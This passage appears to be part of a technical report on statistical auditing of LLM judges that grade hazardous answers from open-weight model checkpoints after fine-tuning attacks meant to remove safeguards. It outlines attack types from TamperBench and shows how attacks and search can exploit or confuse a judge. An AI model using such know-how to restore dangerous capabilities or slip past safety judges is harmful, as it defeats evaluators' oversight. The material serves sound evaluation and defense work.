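To estimate the hazard rate, the evaluator must give every answer some chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal.

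### Sampling uncertain answers more often

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, turn this into a general method. Each answer gets its own selection probability, which is higher where the judge seems less certain. The evaluator makes a separate random draw for each answer and corrects the judge's grades as follows:

estimated hazard rate = average over all answers of [judge's grade + (expert's grade − judge's grade) / selection probability].

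Grades are 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless, and the correction is zero for answers that no expert reads. If every answer is equally likely to be sent to an expert, the method is basic prediction-powered inference. When the probabilities differ, it adds inverse-probability weighting, and the estimate is still right on average even if the judge's confidence doesn't track its accuracy. The method resembles stratified sampling with a separate stratum for each level of confidence.

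Poor confidence scores can still make the estimate very imprecise. For yes-or-no grades, its variance is

variance = [*h*(1 − *h*) + average of *e*(1/π − 1)] / *N*,

where *h* is the hazard rate, *N* is the number of answers, π is an answer's selection probability, and *e* is 1 if the judge graded it wrongly and 0 otherwise. Only the judge's errors add to the average, and an error adds most when its answer was unlikely to go to an expert. The variance is smallest when selection probabilities are proportional to the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong.

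In the earlier example with finer scores, the judge flagged 875 answers, 475 of them wrongly. Of the answers it didn't flag, 1,000 were doubtful, 70 of them hazardous, and 8,125 looked clear, 30 of them hazardous. The table shows how different rules would divide an average of 400 gradings.

| Selection rule | Flagged | Doubtful | Clear | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 35 | 40 | 325 | 1.19 points |
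| Proportional to the chance of error | 330 | 49 | 21 | 1.19 points |
| Proportional to its square root | 184 | 75 | 141 | 0.69 points |
| Square root, but the judge is overconfident about clear answers | 281 | 115 | 4 | 2.5 points |
| Half overconfident rule, half equal probabilities | 158 | 78 | 164 | 0.70 points |

If an answer's selection probability is proportional to the chance of error rather than to its square root, the estimate is only as precise as it would be if every answer had the same probability of selection, because the gain in precision among flagged answers exactly offsets the loss among unflagged ones. The square-root rule is about as precise as Neyman's rule with two strata. Replacing each 0 or 1 from the judge with the expected share of hazardous answers in its group would reduce the standard error further, to about 0.6 points.

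Overconfidence causes the same problem here as it does with Neyman's rule. In the fourth row, experts read only four clear answers on average, and finding one hazardous answer among them would raise the estimated hazard rate by 20 percentage points.

Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the confidence-based rule with equal probabilities. In the last row, the evaluator averages the two probabilities for each answer, so every answer has at least a 2% chance of selection. The mixed rule is nearly as precise as the best rule, even though the judge is still badly overconfident. On average, experts find 86 false alarms weighted 5.5 each, about five doubtful misses weighted 12.9 each, and 0.6 clear misses weighted 49 each. The corrected total is 875 − 475 + 70 + 30, or 500.

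For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès make the confidence-based part proportional to the model's estimated chance of error, without taking the square root. Mixing in equal probabilities largely makes up for this too. In the example, a half-and-half mix gives a standard error of 0.72 points.

They tested the method on a survey that asked Americans whether they approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. A model predicted each person's answer from details such as age and party, and the method chose whose real answers to use. To reach the same precision, it needed about 25% fewer answers than prediction-powered inference that chose people with equal probability, and at least 70% fewer than a random sample without a model. Its 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. But when they trained the model on only ten people, using its confidence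 to choose people could be worse than choosing at random. Retraining the model as answers came in fixed this.

Hazardous answers in the example are much rarer than approval, and rare misses remain a weakness there. Under the mixed rule, experts find none of the 30 clear hazards in more than half of audits. In those audits, the estimate averages 4.7% and its interval tends to be too narrow.

### Choosing the mix when confidence is unreliable

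A fixed half-and-half mix works well in the example, but it loses some precision if the judge's confidence is reliable and may still depend too much on that confidence if it is very unreliable. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mix from data in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. Experts first grade a batch of answers, which counts towards the budget. The evaluator uses these grades to estimate how the judge's errors vary between answers, then calculates the variance for many mixes and picks the mix with the smallest variance.

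A small batch may give a poor estimate of those errors, so the team assumes the estimate could be off by up to a set amount and chooses the mix with the smallest worst-case variance. The larger that amount, the closer the selection probabilities are to equal. The team also tried different ways of mixing, and recommends raising the two probabilities to powers that sum to 1, multiplying them, and rescaling the result to fit the budget.

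In three of their tests, GPT-4o labelled texts for political leaning, politeness and misinformation and stated in words how confident it was in each label. Setting each text's probability of selection for human labelling directly from this confidence often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and some probabilities became tiny. The robust version did about as well as the better of this method and equal probabilities, and sometimes clearly better than both.

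Li and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, the chosen mix is at least as precise as either rule alone, provided the evaluator's estimate of the best mix becomes accurate as the data grow. Like the pilot described earlier, an initial batch of 80 answers from the invented example would contain too few of the judge's misses to show where they occur. The result would then depend heavily on the size of the safeguard, which the team acknowledges is hard to choose.

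Matching the precision of equal-probability sampling also doesn't ensure that the judge helps, because basic prediction-powered inference is less precise in the example than the expert grades alone. With a budget this small, the evaluator would do better to fix the half-and-half mix in advance and use all 400 gradings for the audit itself.

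## Dividing expert time among many attacked checkpoints

The audits described so far estimate one hazard rate for all 10,000 answers in the invented example. But those answers come from 40 attacked checkpoints, and an evaluator usually also wants to know which attacks, if any, restored dangerous knowledge. The evaluator then has to draw conclusions about each of the 40 models from the same 400 expert gradings.

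### How many checkpoints a search produces

A study can produce far more than forty attacked checkpoints. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Because an attacker can vary settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings on each model for eight of the attacks. The ninth attack was too expensive to repeat, so it was run once per model. That makes 321 runs per model and 6,741 in total. Grading ten answers from each of one model's 321 runs, at five minutes per answer, would take experts about 268 hours.

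TamperBench used GPT-4o mini rather than experts to grade answers. The model applied StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model being tested refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each model and attack, TamperBench reported the highest-scoring trial among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its original accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. On each of the 21 models, at least one attack scored above 0.74.

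These scores measure compliance and persuasiveness. The team also read ten answers from each of eight models before and after an attack, but they sorted the answers by form (such as direct reply, refusal or incoherent text) and did not check whether any would help an attacker.

A high score can be misleading. Without the capability limit, the highest-scoring trial of one attack on Qwen3-8B came from a checkpoint whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%. The judge rated the checkpoint's answers as harmful, but a model that had lost so much knowledge would probably be of little use to an attacker.

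Even with the limit, a high-scoring checkpoint may have lost the knowledge that matters. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues compared several tests across 48 combinations of model and attack, and found that changes on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to changes on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator of biological hazards would therefore need to base the limit on a separate biology test.

### What ten gradings can show

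Dividing 400 gradings equally among 40 checkpoints gives each checkpoint ten. At a hazard rate of 5%, the standard error of one checkpoint's estimated rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10), or about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself.

If all 40 checkpoints had a hazard rate of exactly 5% and experts graded 10 answers from each, they would find no hazardous answers on about 24 checkpoints, one on 12 or 13, and two or more on three or four. The evaluator would see rates of 0%, 10%, and 20% or more, and could easily conclude that most attacks had failed and a few had worked very well. To bring the standard error down to 2 percentage points for every checkpoint, experts would have to grade about 80 of each checkpoint's 250 answers, or 3,200 in total, which is eight times the budget.

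The judge has graded all 250 answers from each checkpoint, so its flag rates vary much less by chance, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every checkpoint, evaluators can compare checkpoints by these rates and use expert grades only to check the judge overall.

### When the judge's errors differ between checkpoints

Suppose two checkpoints each gave 20 hazardous answers among 250. The judge catches 80% of them on the first checkpoint, its usual sensitivity, but only half on the second, perhaps because the model now writes tersely. Experts who read every flagged answer would confirm 16 hazardous answers on the first checkpoint and 10 on the second. If the second checkpoint had a new safeguard, the safeguard would appear to have prevented more than a third of the hazardous answers, although it had prevented none.

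Correcting both checkpoints' flag rates with the same judge error rates does not help. The judge flags 11.0% of answers from the first checkpoint and 8.6% from the second, including false alarms. Assuming 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity for both, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives hazard rates of 8.0% and 4.8%, although the true rate is 8% for both.

Experts could reveal the problem by grading unflagged answers, but they would have to grade many of them. The first checkpoint has 4 misses among about 222 unflagged answers, and the second has 10 among about 228. If experts graded 100 from each, they would find about two misses in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

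There are good reasons to expect such differences. One of the attacks in TamperBench trains the model on French text, and another trains it to begin its answers with a disclaimer about educational use. Either could affect a judge's grades. The benchmark also shows how a generally reliable grader can fail on one checkpoint. A program that graded multiple-choice answers on MMLU-Pro by looking for a letter agreed with a language model's grading 98.4% of the time. But one safeguarded model often wrote out the option without its letter, so the program gave it 18%, while the language model gave it 24%.

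In the same study, whether another safeguard, called CRL, appeared to help depended on which of the two StrongREJECT judges was used. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the average score across malicious attacks was 0.85 both with and without CRL. With a smaller model trained to imitate such scores, the average was 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 answers and found that standard judges greatly overstated how often attacks succeeded. It warns that an attack's reported success rate may rise only because the attack triggers more false alarms from the judge.

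A bias can also hide a real difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows this with a worked example for the software package evalstats, using synthetic data. In the example, a student adds style rules to an AI system that gives feedback on practice job interviews. Arawjo built in a true gain of 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the rules also make the feedback shorter, and he made the judge reward length. The two effects almost cancel. On 60 interviews, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, with a 95% interval of −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem useless.

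The student then grades 15 of the items in both versions. After correction by prediction-powered inference, the new version is ahead by 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). The usual agreement check would not have warned the student, because the intraclass correlation between student and judge was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. In repeated simulations, the correction changed the verdict about 63% of the time. An attack that restores dangerous knowledge but shortens answers could look like a failure in the same way.

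The opposite error appeared in real data. Arawjo took English learners' essays on four topics, which trained raters had scored about equally (p = 0.47). A panel of six judges agreed fairly well with the raters (kappa = 0.66), but its raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction with 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

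Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. For 40 checkpoints, that would mean 40 separate audits.

### Picking the checkpoint with the most flags

Reporting the highest score adds another error, even if the judge is equally accurate on every checkpoint. Suppose again that all 40 checkpoints have a hazard rate of 5%, so each of a checkpoint's 250 answers has an 8.75% chance of being flagged. The average checkpoint gets 22 flags, but the highest of the 40 gets 32 on average, or 12.8%. Correcting this for the judge's error rates gives a hazard rate of 10.4%, about twice the true rate. The extra flags are due to chance, and new answers from the same checkpoint would average 22 flags.

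The table compares this with checkpoints that really differ. The judge's sensitivity is 80% throughout.

| Checkpoint | True hazard rate | Judge's false-alarm rate | Average flags among 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 22 |
| Highest of 40 ordinary ones | 5% | 5% | 32 |
| Twice as hazardous | 10% | 5% | 31 |
| Answers that confuse the judge | 5% | 10% | 34 |

If one of the 40 checkpoints were twice as hazardous as the others, it would have the most flags less than half the time. A checkpoint whose answers doubled the judge's false alarms would have the most flags more often than that, even though it was no more dangerous than the rest. Choosing checkpoints by flag count therefore selects for luck and judge errors as well as hazard.

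An automated search makes this worse, because it uses the judge's score to decide what to try next. In TamperBench, the search program looked for settings that raised the StrongREJECT score, so it could have favoured settings that exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which studies how a fixed judge's errors change with each new version of the system it grades, points to a similar effect in training. When developers optimise a model against a fixed scoring model, the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall.

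### Sharing error rates within a family of attacks

Evaluators can get larger samples without extra grading by pooling expert grades from similar attacks. They could divide the 40 checkpoints into four families of ten, such as full fine-tuning and training on translated text, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each family. Each family would get only 100 of the 400 gradings, with about five hazardous answers among them. If the judge caught four of those five, its sensitivity for that family could be between about 38% and 96%. Pooling all 40 checkpoints narrows the range to between 58% and 92%, but that range applies to each family only if the judge does equally well on all of them.

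Pooling also has a limit that more gradings cannot remove. Take the two checkpoints with 20 hazardous answers each, and suppose the evaluator knows exactly that the judge's average sensitivity across them is 65%. The corrected hazard rates are then 10% and 6%. Their average of 8% is correct, but the false difference between them remains. Pooled error rates can therefore support a statement about a family of attacks as a whole, but not about which of its members is worst. Fiedler's reversed comparison of two models shows that such a ranking can be wrong even when confidence in it is high.

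Grouping answers by their features may work better than grouping them by attack. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* mentions ANCHOR, a method that applies a judge's measured error rates to new models according to observable features of what it grades. In a hazard evaluation, useful features might include language, length and whether the model attempted an answer. One checkpoint could then write short answers more often than another without distorting the comparison, as long as the judge treats short answers from both alike.

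### Pulling estimates towards the average

Partial pooling is a compromise between giving every checkpoint its own estimate and giving all of them the same one. The evaluator moves each checkpoint's estimate part of the way towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

adjusted rate = *w* × checkpoint's own rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate,

*w* = true variance between checkpoints / (true variance between checkpoints + sampling variance).

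If the checkpoints' true hazard rates differ a lot, or experts have graded many answers from each, *w* is close to 1 and the adjustment barely changes the estimates. Suppose the true rates in the example have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4 points. With ten gradings each, *w* is 16 / (16 + 47.5), or 0.25. A checkpoint with no hazardous answers among its ten gets an adjusted rate of 3.7% instead of 0%, and one with two gets 8.8% instead of 20%. The typical error falls from about 7 points to 3.5, without any more expert time.

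Shrinkage also counteracts the luck in picking the highest flag rate. When all 40 checkpoints are identical, their flag rates vary about as much as chance alone would produce, so the estimated true variance is close to zero and the highest rate of 12.8% moves almost all the way to 8.75%. But if one checkpoint stands out because its answers confuse the judge, the difference in flag rates is real and much of it remains.

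However, shrinkage does the most harm to the estimates that matter most. A checkpoint with a true hazard rate of 20% would get an adjusted rate of only 8.8% on average. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes more generally that shrinking estimates reduces the total error over many tasks but can undermine valid conclusions about any single task. An evaluator looking for one successful attack among many failures should therefore report the unadjusted expert counts too.

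Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, first correct the judge within each group of answers, then pull the corrected rate towards what the judge's own grades suggest for that group, instead of towards the average of all groups. The data determine how strong this pull is. A checkpoint with many flags would therefore keep a high estimate, which helps if the flags are right. If the judge errs unusually often on that checkpoint, its estimate moves towards a misleading value.

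Hierarchical models do the same job in one calculation by jointly estimating the individual rates and how much they vary. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates a comparison of two models on three tasks, one of which has few questions. An ordinary bootstrap interval misses a real difference between the models because the small task adds so much noise. A hierarchical model reduces the noise from that task.

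*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of biological risk, used partial pooling to compare people who had a language model with people who had only the internet on five laboratory tasks. The team fitted statistical models with and without pooling across tasks and chose a pooled one because it predicted held-out results better. But five laboratory tasks may have more in common than 40 attacks, some of which fail completely while others succeed.

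A hierarchical model also produces an estimate for a checkpoint with no expert grades, using data from the other checkpoints. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits such models to rankings of AI agents, warns that they can produce estimates for comparisons with little supporting data but cannot supply the missing evidence.

### Grading the same questions on every checkpoint

Some questions are much easier to answer dangerously than others. If experts grade ten random answers from each checkpoint, one checkpoint may look more dangerous only because its sample contained easier questions. Grading answers to the same ten questions for every checkpoint removes this source of error. Liu and colleagues found that using the same questions helps when ranking systems. It requires no extra grading, and experts may work faster when they grade many answers to one question.

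Using the same questions for every checkpoint helps more when the hazard rate varies more between questions. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, then with ten gradings per checkpoint, using the same questions reduces the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints from 9.7 to 8.7 points. The reduction is worth having, but the estimate is still far too imprecise to separate most checkpoints.

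The same design is bad for estimating the overall hazard rate. All 400 gradings cover only ten of the 250 questions, so the standard error is about 3.3 points, compared with 1.1 for 400 randomly chosen answers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows how easily an analyst can overlook this, using the example of an agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. An analyst who treats the 400 attempts as independent gets a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct value is 7.3 because more attempts at the same tasks reveal little about other tasks.

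As a compromise, the evaluator could divide the 40 checkpoints into ten groups of four and give each group its own ten questions. Experts would then cover 100 questions with the same 400 gradings. The standard error of the average would be about 1.2 points, and the evaluator could still compare checkpoints within a group on the same questions.

Arawjo recommends at least 15 human grades per condition, and ideally 30, with the same items graded in every condition when the comparison is paired. For 40 checkpoints, that means 600 to 1,200 grades. With 400 grades, the evaluator could cover 26 checkpoints at 15 each or 13 at 30 each. Even 30 grades per checkpoint is low for rare hazards, because if 5% of answers are hazardous, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing no hazardous answers.

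### A random minimum for every checkpoint

Most checkpoints may be uninteresting, but if evaluators send experts mainly to those with many flags, they can overlook a checkpoint where the judge misses most of the hazardous answers. Suppose 50 of a checkpoint's 250 answers are hazardous and the judge catches only 10 of them. With 10 false alarms, the checkpoint has 20 flags, slightly fewer than average, so experts would probably not review it. This repeats verification bias at the level of whole checkpoints.

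Grading a minimum number of random answers from every checkpoint guards against this. Five random answers from that checkpoint would include at least one hazardous answer 67% of the time, and ten would do so 89% of the time. Five per checkpoint takes 200 gradings, half the budget. It also produces false leads, since about nine of the 39 ordinary checkpoints would show at least one hazardous answer. The evaluator can treat a hazardous answer as a reason to have experts grade more answers from that checkpoint.

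If the evaluator uses earlier results to decide where to look next, every answer must have a known chance of selection at each step. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, study this for public chatbot rankings, where people vote on pairs of models and the organiser chooses the pairs partly from earlier votes. Their method weights the votes by inverse probability and uses a judge to make the estimates more precise. They prove that with an imperfect judge, some random sampling must continue to keep the estimates reliable. A better judge lets the organiser do less of it. In simulations, their procedure for reducing random sampling lowered evaluation costs by up to 53%.

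Ranking many models is hard even with far more human grades than a hazard evaluation can collect. Sargent and colleagues cite a public mathematics ranking from October 2026 in which the top-ranked model's true position could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

### Sampling for an average or for a worst case

An evaluator who wants the average hazard rate over all checkpoints should spread the gradings widely. It does not matter which checkpoint an answer came from. Allocating 400 gradings by Neyman's rule gives a standard error of 0.7 points.

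But the average over attacks is an odd basis for a decision, because it depends on which attacks the evaluator happened to try. Adding 40 attacks that fail completely would halve the average from 5% to 2.5% without making the model any safer, since an attacker would keep the checkpoint that worked.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues report each model's highest score over all attacks and the average of its best scores from each type of malicious attack. They use the average as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need to do. Both measures leave out the weaker trials and any attacks that the team did not try, so even a perfectly measured highest score is only the worst case found so far. In one of their experiments, for example, the best trials scored about 0.63 when the attack used 64 harmful training examples and about 0.70 when it used 3,000.

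To estimate a worst case, the evaluator has to search for the worst checkpoint and then measure it. The search can use any clue, including flags, the random minimum and knowledge of which attacks tend to succeed. The chosen checkpoint's high score is probably partly luck, so the measurement needs fresh answers. New answers to the same questions remove the luck in the first set, but new questions are better because the attack's settings may happen to suit the questions used in the search. Experts also have to grade a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, because the checkpoint may have ranked first through the judge's mistakes.

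A shortlist makes it less likely that the evaluator picks the wrong checkpoint. In the earlier example, the checkpoint that was twice as hazardous as the others ranked first by flags less than half the time, but it would be in the top five about three-quarters of the time.

The table compares three ways of using the 400 gradings. The comparison assumes that the judge has its usual error rates and grades a large batch of fresh answers, and that the evaluator uses Neyman's rule to divide the expert gradings between flagged and unflagged answers.

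| Use of the 400 gradings | Standard error of the average over 40 checkpoints | Standard error for one chosen checkpoint with a 10% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten for every checkpoint | 0.7 points | 6 points, plus the bias from choosing it |
| Five for every checkpoint, then 200 on fresh answers from the top one | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Five for every checkpoint, then 40 on fresh answers from each of the top five | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |

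Holding back half the gradings makes the estimate of the average somewhat less precise but greatly improves the precision of the worst-case estimate. Producing the fresh answers and having a model grade them takes few resources by comparison.

The highest of five finalists' estimates still tends to overstate that checkpoint's hazard rate, though by less than the highest estimate from the full set would. If all five had a hazard rate of 10%, the highest estimate would average about 13.5%. The evaluator can calculate a 99% interval for each finalist, which keeps the chance that any of the five intervals misses its checkpoint's true rate at about 5%. Alternatively, experts can grade another fresh batch of outputs from the checkpoint with the highest estimate.

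An evaluator who only needs to show that some attack produced a hazardous answer can skip all this, because one confirmed flag is enough.

### When the judge itself changes

Testing 40 checkpoints may take weeks, and evaluators may want to compare the results with those from a model tested months earlier. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may have changed it in the meantime. If the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 93%, the flag rate rises by about two points, and every checkpoint tested after the change looks more dangerous than it would have before.

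*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the system under test has changed. Before monitoring begins, people grade a fixed set of answers, called anchors. The current judge then regrades a random anchor at regular intervals, and the method tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. Changes in the system cannot affect this gap because the anchors stay the same, so a shift in the gap means the judge has changed.

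Repeatedly checking the gap with an ordinary significance test causes too many false alarms. When Li ran such a test after every new anchor grade, it raised an alarm in 75% of the simulated runs in which nothing had changed. His method instead places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the winnings ever reach the alarm threshold is at most 10%, however often the evaluator checks.

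A second process of the same kind monitors the system's scores. A judge that becomes stricter lowers these scores too, so both alarms may go off. The method therefore attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first or within a set number of items after the system alarm. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system.

Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers with two real changes. In the first test, a slightly more lenient version of Gemini replaced the original judge. The method detected this in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one regrading for every five items, typically after about 500 items, but in only 4 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 items. In the second test, the same judge received a stricter prompt, and the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it allowed 300 items between the alarms.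 Too few anchors can also cause the method to misidentify what changed. In a simulated change to a harsher judge, the method with the smaller anchor set wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

An evaluator of attacked checkpoints can usually take a simpler approach and grade all the answers again at the end with one fixed version of the judge. The answers stay on file, so the evaluator doesn't have to react as scores arrive, as a company monitoring a live product does. Regrading the 10,000 answers in the example would cost about $33 at the rate RAND paid. Anchors are most useful when the provider has withdrawn the old version of the judge or when the evaluator wants to reuse error rates from an earlier audit.

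The 400 answers from that audit can serve as anchors without new expert time. If the judge's specificity fell to 93%, it would flag about 27 of the 380 harmless anchors instead of 19. A fall in sensitivity would be harder to notice because the set contains only about 20 hazardous answers. The evaluator should therefore add confirmed hazardous answers from other audits.

Anchors contain none of a new checkpoint's answers, so they cannot show whether an unchanged judge makes more mistakes on that checkpoint. Experts must still grade a random sample of each new checkpoint's answers, even when the judge passes every anchor test.
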